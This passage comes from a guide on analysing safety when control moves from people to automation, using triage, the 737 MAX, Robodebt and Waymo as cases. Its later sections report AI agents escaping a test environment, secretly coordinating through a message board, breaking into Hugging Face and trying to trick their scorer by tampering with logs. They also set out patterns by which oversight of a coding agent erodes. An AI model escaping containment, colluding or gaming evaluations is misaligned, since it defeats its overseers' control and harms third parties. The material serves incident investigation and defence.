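The older research gives some reasons to expect a low figure. Bainbridge cites experiments from around 1950 which found that even highly motivated people could keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour when little happened on it. She also notes that making operators write down readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can record numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, a nurse who has to click "confirm" for every patient could click without noticing what they are confirming.

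In the triage example, the software gives a low rank to 144 patients a day, of whom 1.2 on average are urgent. The nurse would confirm about 120 low ranks for each one she should change. However, Neogi and colleagues emphasise that the 1951 report called people poor *passive* monitors, and that bad tools or badly designed tasks can cause failures that look like human limitations. A nurse who talks to each patient is monitoring actively rather than watching a still display, so the experiments may be a poor guide to how she would perform.

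Checking a computer's work can make results worse. Bainbridge describes a 1980 study in which performance fell when operators had help from a computer, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

The hospital would do better to measure the 40% catch rate than to guess it. It could run simulated shifts like those suggested for training and count how many wrongly ranked patients the nurses correct. Estimating a rate near 40% to within about ten percentage points would take roughly 90 wrongly ranked patients. Wrong ranks should be rare in each shift, because if every fifth rank were wrong, the nurses would soon become suspicious and check more carefully than they do at work.

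### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act asks

European law makes human oversight a requirement for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, which include systems for emergency patient triage. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

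- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely

Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

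These duties do not apply yet. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

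Article 14 covers the rights to override and suspend, along with much of the information check. It is less specific about time and workload. Huang criticises it for not specifying the level at which oversight must operate, so a company might satisfy the article by letting people approve individual operations while nobody watches the outcome.

Under Design B, the hospital could address every item in the list above on paper by training the nurse, warning her about automation bias, explaining the scores, and giving her buttons to override and stop the software. She would still miss 60% of the software's errors. Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate, so the hospital would have to choose one itself and test whether its nurses can reach it on a busy shift.

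## Checking what changes when control is moved

Moving a decision from a person to software can remove unplanned benefits, much as the wristbands would have removed the nurse's reason to touch each patient. An analyst who studies only the new design may miss the loss of these benefits.

An analyst can look for such losses by applying the ordinary STPA steps to both arrangements and comparing the results, though this comparison is not a separate published procedure. The losses and safety constraints stay the same, because patients need the same protection whoever ranks them. The analyst draws the old control structure as people actually worked in it, draws the new one beside it, and asks five questions.

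| Question | What to compare | At the triage desk |
|---|---|---|
| Which control actions are new? | Commands and decisions | The software assigns ranks, and the nurse overrides them |
| Who lost a veto or an override? | Who could stop or reverse each decision | The nurse can no longer hold back a rank until she has seen the patient |
| What feedback disappeared? | Information, including informal information | She no longer looks at and touches every patient |
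| Whose process model is out of date? | What each controller believes about the others | Doctors still assume that a nurse has examined everyone with a low rank |
| How did time and workload shift? | Minutes per decision, and the busiest hour | Most patients take her less time, but she must now search for the software's mistakes |

The analyst then repeats the third and fourth steps of STPA for every control action that a difference affects. Outdated process models are easy to overlook because the people who hold them may never use the software. The comparison should also include the old system's faults, such as the mistakes tired nurses made on night shifts.

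### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. At a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), the new engines made the control column feel lighter than certification rules allowed. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

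The first version of MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only when sensors showed both a high angle of attack and a high g-force. Boeing then extended it to lower speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the g-force condition. After that, a false reading from one angle-of-attack sensor could activate MCAS. If the pilots trimmed the nose back up, it could activate again five seconds later.

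| | Earlier 737 | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| Control action | The autopilot and a speed-trim function could move the stabiliser | MCAS could also push the nose down, repeatedly, while the pilots flew by hand |
| Veto | Pulling back on the column stopped nose-down trim | Pulling back did not stop MCAS |
| Override | One switch cut off automatic trim and left the pilots' electric trim working | Either switch cut off both |
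| Feedback | On recent aircraft, a warning showed that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed | The warning did not work on most aircraft |
| Process model | The manual described the functions that moved the stabiliser | The manual left out MCAS |

Boeing removed the control column's ability to stop MCAS because pilots would already be pulling back in the situations MCAS was for, and the old cut-out would have triggered each time.

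In STPA terms, the unsafe control action is "MCAS gives nose-down trim when the angle of attack is normal". Boeing considered this possibility but counted on pilots to recognise the problem and respond within about three seconds. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser directly, so the pilots did not face the other alarms that a false sensor reading sets off, including a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude. According to a 2020 report by the US House of Representatives' transportation committee, one Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in an earlier simulation and judged the result catastrophic.

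On 29 October 2018, a sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. The captain trimmed the nose back up more than 20 times, then handed over to the first officer, who trimmed less. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The day before, another crew had flown the aircraft with the same fault and a third pilot in the cockpit. They switched off the electric trim and landed safely. But their written report did not mention that the control column had shaken or that they had switched off the trim, so the next crew did not learn what had worked.

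Boeing then told airlines about MCAS and reminded pilots of the cut-out switches. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 used them. That left only a hand wheel for adjusting the trim, which they could not turn against the force of the air at that speed. Flight data suggest they switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died. On an earlier 737, they could have cut off the automatic trim alone, although Boeing's checklist called for using both switches.

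Nobody enforced the constraint that automatic trim must not push the nose down further than the crew can correct in time. Regulators grounded the aircraft around the world, for 20 months in the United States. The revised software compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle of attack rises, and pilots can always counter it by pulling back. The warning about disagreeing sensors now works, and pilots must train in a simulator. These changes kept the automation but reduced its authority and gave pilots the information and means to overrule it.

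### Robodebt

Many Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The Department of Human Services compared recipients' reported earnings with pay figures from the tax office, and a mismatch could mean it had paid someone too much. Before 2015, staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to supply more detailed pay records. The department could raise a debt only after this review.

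The scheme now called Robodebt started in 2015 as a budget measure. It treated the tax office's figures as the main evidence, even when neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed them. In July 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported that the scheme relied heavily on "income averaging", which spread a person's earnings evenly over the fortnights in a longer period.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year. She earns nothing in the other 13 fortnights, while she is studying and claiming a benefit. She reports this correctly. Averaging spreads her A$13,000 over all 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned A$500 in each. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$300 a fortnight, she appears to have received A$100 too much in each of the 13 fortnights when she claimed it. The department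 bills her A$1,300, although she owes nothing.

Students were especially likely to have this problem because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide, according to *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation by someone who wrote an expert report for the Commission. The law required the department to use what a person had actually earned in the fortnight. The missing constraint was therefore that the department must not raise a debt without evidence that the person was overpaid in the fortnights concerned.

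Under the new arrangement, the department lost the chance to notice its mistakes. The compliance officer could no longer drop a case before it became a debt, and calls to recipients and employers, which might have revealed that someone had worked for only half the year, were no longer routine. Checking was left to the recipients, who had to disprove a debt, often with payslips and bank statements from several years earlier. Community Legal Centres Australia, in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, points out that the department had the power to demand those documents itself.

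Mortgage Business's *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reported that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019. That is roughly 90,000 people a year, compared with 20,000 manual reviews before, only some of which would have led to a debt. AAP's *Government agrees to robodebt inquiry recommendations* reported that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The scheme also caused distress. The Australian Government's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the Commission as writing that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money".

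The department did receive another kind of feedback. The public was heavily criticising the scheme by the end of 2016, but it continued for almost three more years, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. AAP also reports evidence that officials ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal. A control diagram would have shown arrows for complaints and legal advice, and both channels existed, but the people who received the complaints and advice did not act.

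In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income. It later agreed to a settlement of A$1.2 billion, most of it refunds and cancelled debts, and in September 2025 to a further A$475 million in compensation. In its response to the Commission, the Australian Government promised to put people back at the centre of its services, and it has created thousands of permanent jobs. This moved control back towards people, but the change in what counts as evidence of a debt matters more than the new jobs, because an officer who had to apply the averaging rule by hand would have produced the same false debts.

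### The San Francisco power cut

A human driver who reaches a junction with dead traffic lights decides alone when to cross. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, divided this decision between software and people. The software treats the junction as a four-way stop, but sometimes requests a remote worker's confirmation that it is safe to go, and the car waits for the answer. Waymo introduced these checks out of caution in its early days, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

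On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The timeline below combines Waymo's filing to the state's public utilities regulator (Waymo, 2026) with the city's reply (San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency, 2026). The mayor's message comes from Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

| Time | Event |
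|---|---|
| About 12:00 p.m. | Traffic lights start to fail, and Waymo's cars have no notable trouble |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car out of the way |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | The city dispatches an ambulance, which a stopped Waymo car then delays by 40 minutes |
| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for a building fire, and a Waymo car blocks one of their vehicles |
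| 5:46 p.m. | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive about the blocked fire engine |
| 5:53 p.m. | A dispatcher who called Waymo about the same fire is still on hold |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | The city receives more reports of problem cars than at any other time |

Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted as needing outside help. That is about two stops per car, so several accounts, including one by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, are wrong to describe more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Some of the stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic. More than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself, and the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day.

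The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 involved blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was 41 minutes late. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency accepts that it can't use its records to separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut. It also believes many incidents are missing from the records because staff were too busy to write them down.

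#### Why the check failed

Waymo has about 70 remote workers for about 3,000 cars, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). That team can cope when cars need help at different times for unrelated reasons. Suppose each answer takes one minute. If 35 cars request help at once, they all have an answer within a minute, but if 350 do, the last waits five minutes. In the power cut, hundreds of cars needed help with the same question on the same evening because of a common cause, like the cold that affected both of *Challenger*'s O-rings.

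Designers had to satisfy two constraints. A car must not enter a junction unless it is safe to do so, and a car that can't continue must not block the road. The confirmation check enforced the first constraint by making the car stop and wait for an answer, which violated the second whenever the answer was slow.

Emergency crews had also lost a simple override, which was to shout at the driver to move. With a driverless car, crews try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's speaker, and finally drive the car away themselves if the company can't move it remotely. That evening, the city's dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services, totaling 2 hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. There had been a warning six months earlier, on 8 June, when dispatchers called the hotline five times and got no effective response until the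 mayor sent a text message.

The mayor's knowledge of the fleet was out of date too. Mass Transit reports that more than two hours after Waymo suspended its service, he was still asking whether the cars were off the roads.

Waymo's filing gives the number of requests as the cause, but CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reports that the mobile network failed and the cars lost contact with the company. If the network was the problem, hiring more remote workers would have made no difference.

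#### Which way the repair moved control

Waymo moved control towards the software. The company can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context at dark junctions and reduces confirmation requests. It also added an internal alert for a sudden rise in requests about failed lights, so staff can react sooner.

California moved some control of autonomous vehicles towards emergency services. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes rules that require companies to answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and let local emergency officials electronically order cars out of an area. Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations* reports that the emergency response provisions took effect on 1 July 2026.

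Experts disagree about which way to move control. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings of George Mason University calls for backup remote staff in case of a catastrophic failure. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a connection and that less human involvement would be safer. A car that left the junction before asking for help could satisfy both constraints, although in gridlock it might have nowhere to go.

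No regulator appears to have published a finding on what caused the stoppages, so the explanation still comes mainly from Waymo. The California Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo how it protects passengers during disruptions, then approved an expansion of its service in August 2026. In the commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), staff judged only whether the passenger safety plan met the commission's requirements, and left safety on the road to the Department of Motor Vehicles. A proposed decision the following month, *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), covers matters such as exemptions, permits and airports.

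### Two common claims about moving control

Defenders of a human role in automated systems often claim that a human check makes them safer. Robodebt supports this claim, since an officer who phoned the student could have learned that she had worked for half the year. But the scheme did leave a human check in place by letting recipients dispute their debts, even though they were the people least able to obtain the evidence. Boeing relied on pilots as a check without telling them what they were checking, and in San Francisco the check itself kept cars stopped in the road.

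The four tests for a decision right from the previous section explain these results better than the number of people involved does. The pilots lacked information and time. Waymo's remote workers could apparently judge a junction, but had too many to judge at once. The old compliance officers had the information and authority they needed, and a limited number of files.

Automation can remove slips and lapses of attention, but it doesn't remove all human error. Mistakes in the design remain, and they affect everyone the system handles until somebody corrects them. Engineers had decided that one sensor was enough for MCAS, and on the Lion Air flight a repair workshop had miscalibrated that sensor. Robodebt repeated the same wrong calculation every time, so the error in its averaging rule reached hundreds of thousands of people, whereas an officer who misreads a payslip harms one.

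### When moving control reduced harm

These three cases show how moving control can cause harm, but not how often it does, because investigators rarely write reports about changes that worked.

Automatic emergency braking is a counterexample. Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, compared police-reported crashes in 22 states between 2010 and 2014. Cars that only warned the driver ran into the vehicle in front 27% less often than the same models without a warning system. Cars that also braked by themselves did so 50% less often, and had 56% fewer such crashes with injuries. Drivers who paid for these optional systems may have been more careful than others, which would exaggerate the benefit, but that probably doesn't explain why braking did so much better than a warning alone.

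Automatic emergency braking takes over only one decision, in the last seconds before a crash, when a distracted driver has no time to respond. The driver can still brake earlier and does everything else. But cars with both forward collision warning and automatic braking were hit from behind 20% more often. Cicchino's figures don't show why, but the cars may have braked when the drivers behind did not expect it. An analyst comparing the system before and after the change could have identified this risk by asking whose process model was out of date, because the drivers behind still expected a person to control the brakes.

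Waymo has transferred far more control, and told KQED that its cars have 88% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers in San Francisco. If that is right, the transfer has prevented much more serious harm than a few blocked roads would suggest. But the comparison is the company's own, and a crash rate excludes delays such as an ambulance arriving 40 minutes late. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation, which concluded that the cars may reduce many of the risks of human driving but also disrupt emergency responses and have close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.

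KTVU reported in *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) that California ordered Waymo off its freeways in November 2026 because of an "imminent hazard". The order followed what the company called "recent freeway construction zone encounters". A crash rate for San Francisco gives little information about how the same cars handle roadworks on a freeway.

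## Keeping the analysis valid and learning from incidents

A hospital could do all of this work well and still have an unsafe emergency department two years later. The analysis describes the department as it was when the analyst studied it. After that, nurses leave, the vendor updates the software and the winters get busier. When managers deliberately reassign a decision, someone can compare the arrangements before and after. Gradual changes are harder to notice because nobody decides to make them.

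### Why sound controls decay

Jens Rasmussen's 1997 account of risk management explains how an organisation can become unsafe without anyone behaving badly. He described everyday work as varying within three limits: what the organisation can afford, how much work people can manage, and what is safe. Managers cut costs to stay within the budget, and staff find easier ways of working to keep their workload bearable. Both changes tend to reduce the margin of safety. People feel the pressure of budget and workload every day but usually can't tell how close they are to an accident.

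Backup safeguards can hide a lapse in another safeguard. If a nurse skips a check of the waiting room, the receptionist will probably call out when someone looks ill, so skipping the check seems harmless. The Zurich managers who let one air traffic controller work alone at night had years of uneventful nights to reassure them. On the night of the Überlingen collision, the telephone lines and the visual alert, which served as backups, were also off.

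Assumptions can also stop being true without any pressure on staff. Leveson calls it "asynchronous evolution" when one part of a system changes and the other parts do not adjust. If a care home opens near the hospital, the department will see more elderly patients, whose heart attacks are less likely to cause chest pain. The unchanged software could then miss urgent patients more often.

### Indicators based on assumptions

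Many organisations judge their safety by counting minor injuries, which can be badly misleading because slips and cuts have different causes from major accidents such as explosions. After an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, an independent panel found that the company had taken falling rates of personal injury as a sign that its industrial processes were safe.

Leveson proposes monitoring the assumptions behind the safety analysis instead. Her leading indicators are warning signs that an assumption is weakening or has become false. She adapted the idea from assumption-based planning, which the research organisation RAND developed for the US Army. The method also includes actions that help keep an assumption true and preparations in case it fails. If the assumption is that nurses can manage without the ranking software, regular practice would help keep it true,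 and a list of extra staff to call would help if they couldn't.

No organisation can monitor every assumption, so Leveson advises choosing those that could plausibly fail with serious results. She recommends this over estimating how likely each failure is, because people tend to underestimate how likely something is if they have never seen it happen.

These are three indicators for the triage example, with invented figures:

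| Assumption | Measure | Threshold | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse checks the waiting room every 20 minutes | Longest gap between checks in each shift | Over 20 minutes in two shifts in one week | Senior clinician, who can send help |
| The software misses fewer than 5% of urgent patients | Patients with an urgent final diagnosis whom the software ranked low | 15 in 30 days, out of about 360 urgent patients | The manager who approves software updates |
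| Nurses can rank patients if the clinician suspends the software | Days since each nurse last spent an hour ranking patients without it | Over 90 for any nurse on the rota | Head of nursing |

Each threshold should give the owner time to act. In the earlier example, an urgent patient with a low rank reached treatment after 37 minutes and would have come to harm after 40. A gap of more than 23 minutes between checks would therefore be too long, and the 20-minute threshold gives a little warning. The software's limit is 5%, or 18 misses in 360, so the alarm at 15 misses comes before it. Some alarms will be false. If the software's true miss rate were 3%, chance alone would produce 15 or more misses about one month in eight.

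The number of overrides would be a poor indicator by itself. If overrides fell by half, the software might have improved, or the nurses might have stopped checking it.

### Tracing ordinary variation with FRAM

Each indicator covers one assumption, but small changes can also combine. Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) addresses this problem.

The analyst first lists the system's functions, which are the activities that people, machines and organisations carry out, and describes up to six aspects of each. For the nurse's function "check the waiting room", they might be:

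| Aspect | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function, or what it works on | Patients who are waiting |
| Output | The result | Patients who look more ill than their rank suggests |
| Precondition | What must be true before it starts | Reception has entered the patients |
| Resource | What it uses | The nurse's time |
| Control | What regulates it | The hospital's rules for raising a rank |
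| Time | Limits on when it happens | Every 20 minutes |

Next, the analyst describes how each output varies on an ordinary day, usually in its timing and precision. The analyst then traces the couplings between functions, where the output of one becomes an input, resource or other aspect of another. A late or imprecise output can affect the functions that depend on it. Finally, the analyst looks for ways to reduce or monitor the variations that could reinforce one another.

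Suppose on a busy night the nurse checks the waiting room after 22 minutes instead of 20, takes seven minutes instead of six to assess the patient, and waits 12 minutes instead of 10 for a treatment bay. Changing the rank takes another minute, so the total is 42 minutes, which is too late. Nobody would report any of these delays as a fault. They tend to happen together, since a full waiting room causes all three.

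#### Predictions for an AI developer

Alongside the STPA and STECA analyses described earlier, Carlucci and colleagues used FRAM to study how oversight of an AI coding agent might weaken. Their model has six functions. A developer gives the agent a task, the agent writes code, reviewers and automated tests decide whether to accept it, and a monitoring team checks the agent's sessions afterwards. In the background, one group provides the computing infrastructure and another sets policies. The researchers derived four patterns.

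In correlated control drift, several safeguards loosen together. Staff grant more exceptions to the agent's permissions, remove monitoring rules that never find a real problem, and leave the review rules unchanged as the amount of code grows. Each decision is reasonable, but staff make them all under the same pressures. If three checks each miss 10% of harmful changes and their mistakes are independent, one harmful change in 1,000 gets through. If each check drifts to missing 20%, eight in 1,000 get through if the mistakes are still independent, and 200 in 1,000 if all three checks now miss the same changes.

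A gap can also appear suddenly, when the company replaces the agent's model overnight but the monitors are still set up for the old one.

"Codebase saturation" happens more slowly. The agent reads existing code before it writes more, and after some months it has written much of that code, including many of the tests. Any systematic bias in its code can then become part of the standard reviewers use to judge its work. Something similar could happen in the hospital if the vendor retrained the triage software on ranks that nurses had merely confirmed.

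In the fourth pattern, rationale-anchored review, a reviewer who reads the agent's explanation before its code tends to check whether the code does what the agent claims, rather than judging the code independently. Carlucci and colleagues argue that this affects careful reviewers too, so giving them more time may not help. Hiding the explanation until the reviewer has formed an opinion might work better, as when the nurse assesses a patient before seeing the software's score.

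All four patterns are unconfirmed predictions from public documents, although FRAM is meant for work that the analyst can observe. The researchers dropped two other patterns, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management. FRAM also assumes that people and machines are doing their best in imperfect conditions, so it is not designed for an agent that deliberately evades its controls.

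A developer could test the predictions against its own records. Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking the time between an alert and an intervention, the amount of agent-written code per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions to the agent's restrictions. These would also make good leading indicators. The researchers would publish only summaries and give the details to an auditor in confidence, because some of the figures could help an attacker.

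### Investigating with CAST

After an accident, investigators can use Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST), which Leveson divides into five steps:

1. Collect the basic facts: the loss, the hazard, the safety constraints that were not enforced, and the events. The investigator also writes down the questions that each event raises.
2. Draw the control structure as it was at the time.
3. Examine each controller, from the people and machines closest to the event upwards. The investigator asks what each was responsible for, how it contributed, and why its actions made sense given its process model and circumstances.
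4. Look for weaknesses that affected the whole structure, such as poor communication, gradual change or pressure to save money.
5. Recommend improvements, assign someone to each, and check later whether they worked.

Investigators most need to guard against hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was easier to foresee than it was, in the third step. Leveson advises them to avoid phrases such as "failed to" and "should have", which judge people by what the investigator knows now. "The nurse failed to notice that the patient was getting worse" does not explain why the nurse missed it. "The nurse last saw the patient at 2:10, when his pulse was normal, and then had nine new arrivals to assess" gives the investigator circumstances to examine. Leveson also starts by assuming that people were trying to do a good job. If an action looks foolish, the investigator probably does not yet know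 enough about the situation.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for the tests to measure the agents' full abilities.

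The following outline applies CAST to the incident. The dates and actions come from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report. The constraints, assignment of responsibility and explanations are an interpretation, and OpenAI does not present its findings this way.

#### The warnings and the responses

By 26 May, agents in training runs were leaving messages for one another on an improvised message board, and some had reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both around that time.

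On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking evaluation and saw that its agents were using a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, after an internal service crashed, responders found that agents had taken control of it. The responders took the service offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and made repairs. OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July.

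Agents reached the internet again the next day, and the break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Another alert on 19 July led OpenAI to stop the evaluation. The next day, the two companies compared evidence and found the connection.

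| Constraint | Who was responsible | Feedback, relative to 11 July | What OpenAI changed or plans to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents must act only within the test environment | Teams running the tests and their infrastructure | An internal team's observations, about 46 days before | Stricter isolation and network limits, with regular automated testing |
| Someone must stop a test if agents leave their limits | On-call responders | An alert 14 days before | Monitoring of agents' reasoning, urgent alerts at any hour, and a rule to pause when in doubt |
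| Tests must not resume until the controls are adequate | Leaders of incident response, and whoever approved the restart | Evidence of a serious compromise, 6 days before | Clearer authority to approve a restart |
| Affected outsiders must find out quickly | OpenAI's security staff and leaders | An internal alert, 8 days after | Clearer authority over notifying them |

#### Why the responses may have made sense

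Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warnings. That summarizes the outcome fairly, but an investigator using CAST would ask how the warnings looked to the people who received them. The responders on 27 June were looking at a test of hacking ability, so suspicious network activity may have seemed like a normal part of the test. OpenAI gives no reason for the responders' advice, so the investigator would need to interview them.

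The restart on 7 July is easier to explain. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board at the time or understand how much the agents were communicating. Responders had identified the message board more than a week earlier, but the information had not reached these leaders. Their process model was therefore of a damaged service that staff had repaired, and it left out the fact that agents from separate tests were also helping one another.

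The structure also had two broader weaknesses. OpenAI found that the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents, which makes it easier for each team to assume that another is responsible. It had also focused its monitoring of models' written reasoning on agents used for internal coding rather than on research tests.

#### Whether the changes address the causes

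On 19 July, OpenAI began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. Agents had been back on the internet for 11 days by then, so stopping them faster would have made little difference without earlier detection. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That would have been enough time to act, but the alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in and did not lead anyone to stop the test.

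The rule to pause when in doubt may therefore matter more than the extra monitoring. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Previously, a test continued unless someone decided to stop it. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds.

The changes to authority are less definite. OpenAI promises a protocol to clarify who may pause activity, isolate systems and approve a restart, but has not publicly named these people. Carlucci and colleagues found the same gap in the documents of a generic developer, where nobody had clear authority to pause a model. A full CAST investigation would also examine what OpenAI's senior safety bodies knew before July.

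Outsiders have examined the agents' behaviour more closely than the company's decisions. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two staff members from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments were involved between 7 and 13 July. Some tried to trick the program that scored the test, including by trying to tamper with logs. FRAM's assumption that everyone is doing their best would not hold for agents like these.

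Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had limited the investigation to those seven days, but Redwood Research (2026) gives the period as 26 June to 13 July. Even the longer period leaves out the signs in May and the response after 19 July. Most of the evidence about why people at OpenAI acted as they did therefore comes from OpenAI. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR accepts that these could take weeks or months.

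### Reporting control incidents and near misses

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents, which the agencies call "super intelligence". Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits on the task or on human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action, so if a hacker tricks an agent into stealing data, the theft does not count as a control incident.

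An event can be a control incident even if it affects nobody outside the company, so the compromise OpenAI discovered on 5 July, almost a week before the break-in at Hugging Face, would probably have qualified. A near miss carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but does not become one. An agent's unsuccessful attempt to reach the internet on 8 May might be an example.

The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, and include limiting each agent's access, agreeing on how to score incident severity, running drills and building ways to stop agents quickly. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the later practices. Before a restart, the organisation should check that its monitors and shutdown mechanisms work, and test whether the stronger controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying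 what the agent did. It should also document the decision to restart and the remaining risk it has accepted. OpenAI restarted its tests two days after discovering the July compromise. A replay might have prompted someone to ask how the agents had worked together.

After making any legally required reports, organisations may also report incidents and near misses to NIST and the NSA. Near misses are useful partly because they are more common than accidents. At the 5% miss rate invented earlier, the triage software would rank about 18 urgent patients a month too low. If the nurse moved most of them up in time, the hospital would have over 100 near misses a year to study, compared with perhaps one death. It could also learn which safeguards worked. If the receptionist had alerted the nurse in half of these cases, managers would know not to replace the receptionist with a self-service screen.

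Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes tests at the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents took unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 runs. Investigators found no resulting harm. The article proposes a standard record of the agent's task, what it did beyond that task, how people detected and contained it, whom it affected, and the conditions on which work resumed. The record would separate observed behaviour from theories about the agent's intent. A CAST investigator would also need it to include what staff believed and why. The Lion Air crew who survived the first MCAS fault filed a report, but they left out the details that would have helped the next crew.

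Counts of near misses are hard to interpret, because a company that reports 50 may be looking more carefully than one that reports five. Lawyers may also discourage detailed reports. The National Law Review advises companies to consider having a lawyer direct investigations so they stay legally privileged, which could make findings harder to share. At a NIST workshop in May 2026, participants asked for common reporting formats, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. They also noted that AI incidents can be hard to reproduce because the same system may behave differently the next time. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists information sharing and clearer responsibilities among areas for future work.

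In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) criticises the practices for leaving victims exposed. The practices include developers notifying affected parties and setting up channels for their reports. But a reporting channel is useful only to a victim who knows which company to contact. After Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion, it took another four days to learn that the agents were OpenAI's.

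## Judging whether an analysis is good enough

An incident investigation may reveal gaps in a safety analysis, but a hospital should try to find them sooner. It can ask someone who took no part in the analysis to review it. The reviewer can find many of the faults without being an expert in emergency medicine, because they show up in how the parts of the analysis fit together.

### A reviewer's checklist

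| Check | What the reviewer does | Signs of trouble |
|---|---|---|
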